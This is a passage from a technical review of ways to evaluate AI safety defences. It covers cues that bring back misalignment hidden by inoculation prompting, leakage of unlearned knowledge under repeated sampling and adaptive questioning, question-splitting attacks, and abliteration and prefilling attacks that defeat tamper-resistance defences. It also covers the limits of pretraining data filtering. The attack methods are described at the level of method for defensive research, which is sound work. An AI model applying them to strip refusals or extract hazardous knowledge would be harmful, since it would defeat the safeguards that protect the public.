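Leakage also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, to answer trivia questions wrongly. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the emergent-misalignment questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.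 These effects may partly explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and reasoning, but Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning.

### A boundary made from a new word

One possible remedy is to tie the bad behaviour to a cue that no user would type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model to stand for a quarantine mode. They gave the token a meaning through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model read 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode and normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a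 system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode.

The table gives the misalignment rates after fine-tuning. None of the test prompts contains the new token. The risky-advice column covers the topics used in fine-tuning, and the other column averages six broader tests of misalignment.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
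| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

With an ordinary prompt, midtraining more than halved misalignment. Telling the model in plain English that it was in quarantine mode undid nearly all of this improvement. Before the risky-advice training, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 on risky advice and 0.02 on the other tests, so the wording alone cannot explain the rise. The model had evidently learned to associate its bad behaviour with the general idea of a special mode, not just with the token.

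Plain inoculation prompting did at least as well as midtraining overall. It gave lower misalignment on risky advice and about the same on the other tests, without the expense of midtraining. Midtraining was more consistent across seeds in one reinforcement-learning setting, where giving harmful advice was the model's only task. In another, where the model also had to follow formatting instructions, adding similar instructions to the test questions raised misalignment noticeably in the midtrained models but hardly at all in the inoculation-prompted ones. The midtraining recipe also worked poorly on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion.

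### Choosing the cues and controls

There are too many possible cues to test them all, and wording is not a very good guide to which ones will bring back the trained behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt in every example. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. They then tested other system prompts and looked for a way to predict which ones would bring the behaviour back.

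The best predictor of how strongly a prompt acted as a trigger was the similarity between the model's activations just before it began to answer and its average activations for the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the two prompts. In a second experiment, where the suppressed trait was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations but weakly negative for text similarity (−0.24 and −0.19).

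This suggests a way to search with less computation. A tester could run thousands of candidate prompts through the model once each, without generating answers, and then sample answers only for the prompts whose activations are closest to those from training. The method requires the weights and some of the training data. The evidence is only correlational and comes from one family of models, so the test should still include some random prompts to check the screening.

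A good set of cues can reveal differences between defences that plain questions miss. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal and medical advice and compared two defences. The standard defence adds general requests with good answers, in an amount equal to 20% of the bad data. The ContextLift defence replaces half of these examples with copies of the other half, and adds to each copy a sentence about the user's situation taken from a random training prompt. For example, the model may see a user who has a legal problem and gets a good answer to an unrelated request. With general safety data alone, such situations appear only with bad advice, so the model learns to misbehave whenever they come up.

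The cues were single sentences in which a user described a situation in the subject of the fine-tuning, without asking for anything.

| Share of answers misaligned | Security | Legal | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety data, plain questions | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| ContextLift, plain questions | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| General safety data, cued questions | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
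| ContextLift, cued questions | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The general safety data did marginally better than ContextLift on the plain medical questions, but left more than four times as many misaligned answers on the cued ones. The comparison probably favours ContextLift slightly, because the cues and the copied sentences came from the same subjects, though not from the same sentences.

Mai and Kaczér also tested cues about unrelated everyday matters. With general safety data, these cues gave misalignment rates of 1.1% for the security model, 1.7% for the legal model and 11.7% for the medical model. Most of the effect therefore came from the cue's subject, not the presence of an extra sentence. This kind of test needs such a control, as well as a secure-code control like the one Dubiński and colleagues used.

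Scoring can also distort the rates. Like many studies of emergent misalignment, this one counted only coherent answers. With no defence, about 40% of the model's answers to cued questions were incoherent, mostly because they responded to the cue and ignored the question. Excluding them inflated the misalignment rate. A report should give the share of answers excluded in each condition.

Small samples are another problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) rightly tests each version of its defence both with no system prompt and with the inoculation prompt restored, but it samples only five answers to each of the eight questions. If none of those 40 answers were misaligned, the true rate could still be about 7%. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, or 800 per condition.

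The cued test detects defences that have hidden the misbehaviour without removing it. These defences look successful on the plain questions. Each extra cue adds little computation, only another few hundred answers and judgements. Control models need more, but for a seven-billion-parameter model one fine-tuning run took Mai and Kaczér 45 minutes or less on a single H100 processor. Knowing the training data is the harder requirement, because a developer who does not know which examples were bad will have trouble guessing the cues. A clean result on a dozen cues also does not rule out leakage under another cue.

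### Knowledge that unlearning left behind

A test of unlearning needs a standard for what "forgotten" means. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books, uses a model retrained without the data as its standard, because an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen that data. Retraining a large model from scratch just for a test is usually too expensive, so researchers often use data that a model learned late in training and that exists nowhere else. TOFU, for example, consists of questions about invented authors.

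The most direct test is to ask about the forgotten material and compare the answer with the correct one. Extraction scores measure how much help the model needs before it recites a text. The tester gives it the beginning of a forgotten passage, lengthens the beginning one token at a time, and notes the point from which the model completes the rest word for word. For a passage of $n$ tokens that needs a beginning of $k$ tokens, the extraction strength is

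$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

A model that can finish a 100-token passage from its first 20 tokens scores 0.8, and one that needs the first 95 scores 0.05. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared 16 measures of forgetting and found this measure among the most reliable. The paper's rankings of unlearning methods were quite sensitive to evaluation choices.

Membership-inference scores measure whether an outsider could tell that a passage was in the training data, even if the model never recites it. This matters for medical records, for example, because knowing that a hospital's model was trained on a patient's record may reveal the diagnosis. The scores are usually based on how predictable the passage is to the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) scores each token by the probability the model gave it, relative to the other tokens it could have chosen, and averages the lowest 40% of the scores.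 This average tends to be higher for passages from the training data because they contain fewer tokens that the model finds improbable.

The tester then compares forgotten passages with passages the model never saw. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. The privacy-leakage score, as *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives it, is

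$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, meaning that its predictions don't distinguish the two kinds of passage. An unlearned model with the same AUC gets the best score, zero. One with an AUC of 0.1 scores −0.8 because it still predicts the passages it was meant to forget unusually well. One with an AUC of 0.9 scores +0.8 because it predicts them unusually badly. That model has forgotten too much, which also leaks information, because an outsider can recognise the passages by how badly the model predicts them.

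Without the retrained model for comparison, a tester can easily mistake over-forgetting for success. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) showed how this can happen with image classifiers that had unlearned one class of images. A retrained classifier had a membership-inference score of 26.3%. An unlearning method called Amnesiac scored 4.2%, which looks better if lower is always better, and the resulting classifier no longer recognised any images of the forgotten class. But its internal representations of those images had a similarity of only 0.087 to those of retrained classifiers, while separately retrained classifiers scored 0.800 against one another. This comparison needed ten retrained classifiers, which is feasible for small image models but not for large language models.

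### Asking more than once

Most unlearning tests score only the model's single most probable answer to each question. *Leak@k* (2025) shows that this can miss a lot of leakage, because a model may give the first token of a forgotten fact too low a probability for the fact to appear in that answer. Users, however, normally get randomly sampled answers, and once the first token is sampled, the model gives the rest of the fact a much higher probability. Leak@k therefore measures whether a forgotten fact appears at least once in *k* sampled answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* samples 200 answers per question to estimate leakage within 64 answers.

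Repeated sampling asks the same question each time, but a determined attacker would change the question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) lists rephrasing and role-playing among the ways to recover apparently forgotten facts, and warns that high scores on ordinary questions can give a false sense of security. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for questions that reveal more. An attacking model writes 1,500 variations of the original question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores how much of the forgotten answer each reply reveals. The attacking model then rewrites the 20 best prompts, and the cycle repeats for up to five rounds, or 4,220 prompts per fact.

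Rybak and colleagues applied this to several unlearning methods, including negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO trains the model to assign the forgotten answers a lower probability than a reference copy does, and SimNPO does much the same without the reference copy. On 400 TOFU questions, SimNPO looked slightly better than NPO on the extraction measure (0.94 against 0.91, where 1 means complete forgetting) and on how little its answers overlapped with the correct ones (0.65 against 0.61). It looked clearly better on how improbable the correct answers were (0.94 against 0.71). Under adaptive questioning, however, NPO looked better than SimNPO.

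| Share of forgotten facts recovered | NPO | SimNPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 4.75% | 2.00% |
| 10 sampled answers | 7.25% | 18.50% |
| 100 sampled answers | 14.75% | 34.50% |
| 1,000 sampled answers | 18.75% | 45.25% |
| Adaptive search | 36.25% | 60.00% |

SimNPO leaked less than half as much as NPO on the original questions, but about two and a half times as much after only ten samples. The ranking reversed without the adaptive search, although the search recovered many more facts.

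The ranking of the two methods can reverse between experiments. On 100 questions from WMDP-Bio, the search recovered 60% from a model unlearned with NPO and 33% from one unlearned with SimNPO, although their ordinary forgetting scores were nearly the same (0.73 and 0.75). Both models also regained the knowledge along similar curves when fine-tuned on some of the forgotten material. This experiment used larger models and different scoring from the TOFU one, so several things could have caused the reversal.

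The kind of forgetting may also matter. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish removing the influence of particular documents, which is close to what TOFU requires, from removing a whole capability, as in WMDP. Removing knowledge of a few invented authors may need only small changes to a model, while knowledge of biology is spread widely. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to the target text, related material that the model should keep, and general text. The pattern for a given method varied with the model and the benchmark.

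This measure also shows how hard it is to remove a subject without affecting related ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the weights' sensitivity to hazardous biology and cybersecurity text by 7.05% and to harmless text in the same fields by 6.04%, but to general text by only 0.24%. The one-point difference between the hazardous and harmless text is smaller than the uncertainty in the 6.04% figure. A leakage test should therefore come with questions on related subjects, because a method can reduce leakage just by damaging the model's knowledge of the whole field.

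An important weakness of REBEL's design is that the attacking model sees the forgotten answer while it writes its prompts, which a real attacker would not. It may hint at the answer in the question, and the unlearned model may then only be confirming it. The problem is worse on multiple-choice questions, because an attacker who knows the correct letter can look for wording that pushes a model towards that letter, whether or not the model knows any biology. The obvious control is to run the same search on a model that never learned the material and count only the leakage above that level. Rybak and colleagues' main results compare unlearned models with one another, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

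Adaptive questioning finds knowledge that a method has made harder to reach but not removed, which ordinary forgetting scores miss. It also takes by far the most computation of any test in this group. At the full budget, testing 400 facts takes about 1.7 million prompts. The attacking model has to write each prompt, and a judge has to score each response to an open question. The search stops early when it succeeds, so the strongest defences need the most prompts. Repeated sampling is a reasonable first step, because it needs no attacking model and was enough here to show the difference between NPO and SimNPO. The results of adaptive questioning also depend on the search schedule. Rybak and colleagues recovered 42.0%, 47.5% and 51.0% of the facts from one SimNPO model using three different schedules.

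### Harm from harmless answers

An attacker can sometimes get harmful help by asking only questions that look harmless. Someone planning a fraud could ask how banks confirm a customer's identity, what worries older people about their savings, and how to write a reassuring letter. A judge who looks at each answer separately would find nothing wrong, so the attack success rate would be zero.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much the attacker learns from the whole exchange. A small attacking model first answers a dangerous multiple-choice question by itself, and the tester records the probability it gives to the correct option. It then breaks the question into innocent-looking parts, puts these to a more capable model, collects the useful pieces of the replies and answers the original question again. If the probability of the correct option was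 $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after, the impermissible information leakage is

$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Multiplying by $p_1$ gives little weight to large relative gains that still leave the attacker with almost no idea of the answer. If the probability of the correct option rises ninefold from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises ninefold from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is only 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02.

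Glukhov and colleagues chose biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, and applied the same filter to everything that passed between the two models. They compared their method, which splits the question, with PAIR, a jailbreak in which the attacking model repeatedly rewrites one request. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral as the attacker, average leakage on biology was 0.95 with splitting and 0.43 with PAIR. An attacker who started by guessing among four options would have to reach a probability of about 0.81 to score 0.95, and about 0.55 to score 0.43.

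Splitting also set off the filter less often than the jailbreak, about 0.34 times per biology attack compared with 1.15. Splitting leaked more in all four combinations of attacker and subject, although for Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.317).

The score depends on the attacker as well as the defence. An attacking model with good knowledge of the subject has little to gain, and one with very little knowledge may be unable to combine the defended model's answers. To compare two defences, a tester should use the same attackers against both. A run in which the attacking model answers its own sub-questions would also help, since working in steps can improve its answer without any help from the defended model.

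This test catches misuse that cannot be detected by judging answers one at a time, including misuse of a model that resists every jailbreak. It took only about six exchanges per question in these experiments. However, it needs questions with known answers and an attacking model whose probabilities the tester can read, so it suits factual knowledge much better than tasks such as writing propaganda. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that limits this kind of leakage must withhold some information that honest users could have used, so a defence that scores well may be less useful to them.

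A related measure expresses leakage as information per reply, which allows a provider to estimate how many replies an attacker needs. In Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, the attacker wants to learn some hidden property, such as whether a prompt will get past the safeguards or what an unlearned document said. Each reply gives away $I$ bits about it on average. For an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε, their formula for the minimum number of queries is

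$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

For a failure rate of 1%, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. The attacker needs about 660 queries if each reply leaks 0.01 bits, and about 66 if each leaks 0.1 bits.

The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb for replies that each leak a small fraction of a bit. It can't be a strict minimum in every case, because a reply that settles a yes-or-no question leaks one bit and completes the attack in one query, while the formula requires seven. The rule fitted the experiments well. Kaneko and Baldwin tried three kinds of attack on seven models: extracting a hidden system prompt, jailbreaking, and recovering unlearned articles. When the attacks adapted to the replies, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed list of prompts did not follow this pattern, because they did not use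 the information in the replies.

The amount of information in a reply depends partly on what the provider chooses to show. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw the model's token probabilities about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning a few dozen. An attack success rate measured on answers alone would therefore understate the risk for a service that displays reasoning.

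The estimate takes far more resources than the question-splitting test because it needs up to 2,000 queries per attack and a separate network trained to estimate the leaked bits. All three estimation methods that Kaneko and Baldwin used also tend to understate the information in a reply, so the formula will tend to overstate the number of queries an attacker needs. A provider that uses it to limit queries should therefore set the limit well below the calculated figure.

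## Defences that resist fine-tuning but fail under simpler attacks

TAR and SEAM aim to protect open-weight models against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against two simpler attacks that involve no training.

Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove one direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and on which refusal largely depends. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words of agreement, without changing the weights, so that the model continues from them instead of refusing.

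Kuo and colleagues trained both defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct themselves and judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench, undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
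| BeaverTails, undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| HarmBench, undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 (77 elsewhere) | 38 |

Without an attack, SEAM looks like the best defence on all three benchmarks. Under abliteration, it gave almost no protection on AdvBench, where its rate was 96% and the undefended model's was 97%. TAR did much better. On BeaverTails, abliteration raised TAR's rate from 5% to 26%, still far below the undefended model's 85%.

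TAR's advantage depends on the model. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma, abliteration reached 76% against TAR and 93% against no defence. Prefilling had little effect on the eight-billion-parameter Llama but more on some smaller models. It raised the rate from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model with SEAM, while the undefended Qwen stayed at about 30% with or without prefilling.

The last row of the table has two problems. Without any attack, the TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, four times the undefended model's rate. The paper also gives TAR's rate under abliteration as 33% in the main results but 77% in a later test of attack budgets, though both figures are supposed to come from the same full search. Kuo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher figure is more plausible, because five randomly chosen settings already reached 52% in the budget test, and a full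 search should do at least as well as five of its settings.

There are smaller mismatches too. TAR's AdvBench figure is 62% in one place and 68% in another, and SEAM's BeaverTails figure on the one-billion-parameter Llama is variously given as 23%, 38% and 43%. Gaps of ten or twenty points between rows are therefore weak evidence, but SEAM's rise from 0% to 96% is far too large to be explained by these mismatches.

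### What best-of-96 scoring counts

Abliteration has two main settings, the layer at which the attacker finds the direction and the strength of the edit. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations (32 layers and three strengths) and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. Each request therefore had 96 chances to be scored as harmful, so judge errors and chance harmful answers can inflate the success rate. The no-attack column involves no such search, so part of each increase over that column may come from the extra attempts rather than the edit.

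The budget test helps distinguish the two. Kuo and colleagues ranked the settings by how well they worked on a separate set of requests, then used only the best few on the test requests.

| Abliteration success rate (%) | Best 1 setting | Best 5 | Best 20 | All 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 84 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 30 | 47 | 55 | 68 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 58 | 69 | 72 | 73 |
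| BeaverTails, TAR | 6 | 14 | 21 | 26 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 8 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 40 | 56 | 68 | 77 |

Against SEAM, one well-chosen setting was nearly enough on AdvBench and five were enough everywhere, so retries cannot explain its failure. Against TAR on BeaverTails, however, the best single setting reached 6%, one point above the rate with no attack. The rate reached 26% only by combining successes from many settings that each broke a few requests. Some of those successes may be judge errors or lucky retries. Sampling 96 answers per request from the unedited TAR model would be a fair control.

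An attacker can run 96 versions, but has to read through the answers to find the useful ones. An attacker who chose settings at random would need more of them. Twenty random settings recovered about 60% of the full rate on average, while ten chosen in advance recovered 85%. The number of settings needed does not seem to grow with model size, since twenty random settings recovered about the same share on the one-billion-parameter models as on the eight-billion-parameter ones.

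### Why the defences failed

Neither attack teaches the model anything about the harmful subject. Abliteration needs example requests but no harmful answers to them, and prefilling supplies only a few words of agreement. Any harmful content the model produced must already have been in it, which is why Kuo and colleagues argue that these defences protect the model's refusals without removing its harmful knowledge.

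SEAM is the clearest example of a defence that resists fine-tuning but fails under a simpler attack. It damages the model only when an attacker follows the gradient for harmful answers, and abliteration does not use that gradient. SEAM's training also includes a term that raises the model's error on harmful answers, but 96% compliance after one kind of edit suggests that this term removed little of the model's ability to give them.

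TAR's result is harder to explain, because it trains only against simulated fine-tuning but still gave partial protection against an attack it had never simulated. Kuo and colleagues think that its training suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly. When they plotted the activations of abliterated models, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart in the TAR model, closer in the SEAM model and closest in the undefended one. They suggest that a model has to be able to tell the two kinds of request apart to refuse. TAR also reduced the model's general ability somewhat, which could lower the measured rate by making its answers to harmful requests worse rather than by making it refuse more often.

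*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that conflicts with the hypothesis about separation. Its defence trains the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that abliteration looks for, while separate terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. The attacker then finds a direction that carries little information, and erasing it leaves most refusals in place. Both findings could be right, since the requests may stay distinguishable in some way that a single direction does not capture. But a clear separation between harmful and harmless requests in a plot is not good evidence of a strong defence.

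### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, it finds the layer where abliteration would help an attacker most, applies the edit to a copy of the model, and updates the original weights so that the edited copy becomes less likely to give harmful answers. A second loss term preserves the model's normal safe responses. ART closely resembles TAR but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning, and developers can add it to an existing defence.

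Kuo and colleagues tested ART on the small Gemma model with 200 training steps. Abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails fell from 93% to 49% for the previously undefended model, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. Prefilling alone hardly worked on any of the three, but abliteration and prefilling combined still succeeded on 56% to 68% of requests. Abliteration succeeded less often against ART alone than against ART added to either fine-tuning defence, so at least on this model the earlier defence gave no extra protection against abliteration.

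In another comparison, which used the eight-billion-parameter Llama and a different judge, TAR did better than ART alone after fine-tuning, but ART did better when the same weights were abliterated instead. Each defence did better against the attack it had simulated in training. The fine-tuning attack was fairly mild, since only 10% of its 1,000 examples were harmful, so the result does not settle which defence would hold up better against someone who trained only on harmful answers.

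Brugere and colleagues tested ART independently, alongside five other published defences and their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They retrained every defence with three seeds and scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT's trained classifier. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, and lower scores are better.

| Harmfulness score | Undefended | Booster | ART | INSEP |
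| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain abliteration | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Abliteration with an automated search for settings | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Abliteration of several directions | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Prefilling | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

ART worked well against plain abliteration, the attack it trains against, but an automated search for better attack settings undid most of that gain. Under prefilling, and under an attack that removes several directions, the model with ART was more harmful than the undefended one. Booster, a defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning, shows a similar pattern, with weaker protection against plain abliteration. The problem therefore extends beyond TAR and SEAM, and training against a simulated attack can leave a model more vulnerable to a related one.

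Some of this may be unfair to ART. Kuo and colleagues presented it mainly as an addition to other defences, but Brugere and colleagues used it alone, with its published default settings, and were comparing it with their own method. INSEP's results also need care, because the attackers' example requests largely overlapped with its training data, and nobody in that study tried to find a new direction by optimising against the defended model.

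Choosing by harmfulness score alone would have led to a poor choice in several of these tests. On six of the eight models, some other defence had a lower harmfulness score than INSEP, and each time it did so by damaging the model. Latent adversarial training, for example, reduced the harmfulness of a small Llama to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of the harmless requests in the test. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply safety by the worst of three measures of answer quality and by the share of MMLU accuracy retained. On that combined score, ART did worse than no defence on two of the eight models.

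### Jailbreak or tampering?

Kuo and colleagues describe abliteration as an inference-time attack that jailbreaks a model without fine-tuning, but they carry it out by permanently changing the weights. *Deep Ignorance* defines tampering as modifying weights or activations, and abliteration modifies one or the other, depending on the version. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, classes the attack as tampering with open weights. It argues that attackers who want to uncensor a released model mostly use public abliteration tools, not fine-tuning.

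SEAM is an example of the two families of measure disagreeing only if abliteration counts as a jailbreak. In that case, SEAM has a jailbreak success rate of 96% on AdvBench despite having been built to survive fine-tuning. If abliteration counts as tampering, the only jailbreak in the experiment is prefilling, which succeeded on 7% of AdvBench requests with SEAM and 10% without it. SEAM then looks acceptable against jailbreaks, and the disagreement is between tampering attacks that train the model and one that edits it directly.

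Abliteration is more accurately called tampering than a jailbreak, because a jailbreak as usually defined changes only the input. Calling it tampering also makes clear what access the attacker needs. Abliteration requires the weights, so a company that serves its model only through an interface is not exposed to it unless the weights leak. Prefilling requires only control over the start of the reply, which some interfaces and all downloaded copies allow.

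The more practical danger is that neither score covers abliteration. Alignment drop is measured only after fine-tuning, and ordinary jailbreak tests are run on the model as released, before abliteration changes it. A developer could honestly report a small alignment drop and a low attack success rate for SEAM and still miss the attack that breaks it. TamperBench would miss it too, since none of its nine attacks edits the weights without training. The literature on abliteration has the opposite gap. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and exclude it, so their results don't show how INSEP would fare under the attacks that TAR was built to resist.

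For open-weight models, it is sensible to test every defence against both fine-tuning and abliteration and report the worse result. Abliteration takes much less compute than fine-tuning, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Kuo and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need defences that eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal. Filtering the pretraining data comes closest to doing this, and *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough test of filtering. For that paper, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, removing most of the documents on hazardous biology for some models but not others.

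Two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio aim to keep lucky guessing out of the results. One has 868 questions and excludes any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. Instead, the tester compares the probability the model gives to each answer separately. On this version, the filtered models scored at chance before any attack.

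O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the filtered subjects, in about 10,000 steps. They repeated the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, whereas defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not improve the filtered models' biology scores, so a customer is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

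EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that trained the models, claims tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness in its project summary, because its researchers expect that enough good data would eventually undo the filtering. They hope the attacker will not have such data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little money, but that making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

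In a follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of the full fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 on rented hardware. They describe this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, which is slightly too strong, because the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when the runs ended. But the actual cost is evidently small for anyone who has the data.

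Their own experiments tested filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained models with up to three billion parameters to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences cost between $47 and $79 and brought it back to the unfiltered model's level at predicting viral sequences. Smaller models cost less to restore. Protein models are very different from language models, and collections of protein sequences are public, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast for text.

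How long filtering lasts also depends on how recovery is measured. The billion-parameter filtered model that Glarou and Jaggi attacked caught up at predicting medical papers after about 0.1 million tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up on exam questions after 305 million. The models, subjects and filters all differ, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them much better, without learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. More precise filtering helped a little. When individual medical tokens were filtered out, using the method introduced in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model of that size needed 0.23 million tokens to catch up.

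### Putting the answer in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact appears in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered each question once without the abstract (closed-book) and once with it in the prompt (open-book).

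The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test, and ten thousand steps of fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens did not bring them level with the unfiltered model. On the open-book test, which put a paragraph of relevant information in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

The open-book test shows that filtering removes a model's knowledge of facts but leaves its ability to use facts it is given. This is neither a jailbreak in the usual sense, because these models had no refusal training to get around, nor leakage of suppressed knowledge, because the knowledge came from the prompt. The problem matters more now that many models can search the web or a document collection while they work.

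*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found something similar in ordinary models that retrieve documents before answering. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when one of the documents contained the harmful answer, and was safest overall with irrelevant documents, so the extra text alone did not cause the unsafe answers. A Qwen model was the third safest without retrieval but the least safe with relevant documents, so a test without documents would have misranked it.

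O'Brien and colleagues note a reasonable objection to the open-book result. A person who can search for a document can read it without the model, so a model that merely repeats it adds little danger. The questions were also written to be trivial for a reader who has the abstract. The test therefore shows that filtered models can read biology, but not how much they would help someone with a harder task, such as combining many papers into a plan. The result could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted library for trusted users.

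### Circuit breaking as a second layer

Circuit breaking does well on the open-book test because it disrupts the model's processing of harmful text wherever the text comes from, including the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, the models mostly failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Without circuit breaking, the filtered models improved when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, and adding it largely prevented this. Attacks on the activations also worked less well against the combination.

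Filtering resists long fine-tuning but fails when the prompt includes a document containing the answer, whereas circuit breaking resists the document but fails quickly under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the model first and then putting the document in the prompt. This defeated every defence they tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. Once fine-tuning had removed the circuit breaking, the filtered model could use the answer in the document.

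The combined defence does well against fine-tuning when the questions are closed-book, and against documents when nobody has fine-tuned it. It fails when an attack combines fine-tuning with documents, so testing the two separately would miss the failure. Tests of a layered defence therefore need to include attacks in sequence as well as one at a time.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filtering by training models on documents with deliberately false biology, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be harder to replace than gaps would be to fill. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text full of biological terms taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

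### Which harms filtering can reach

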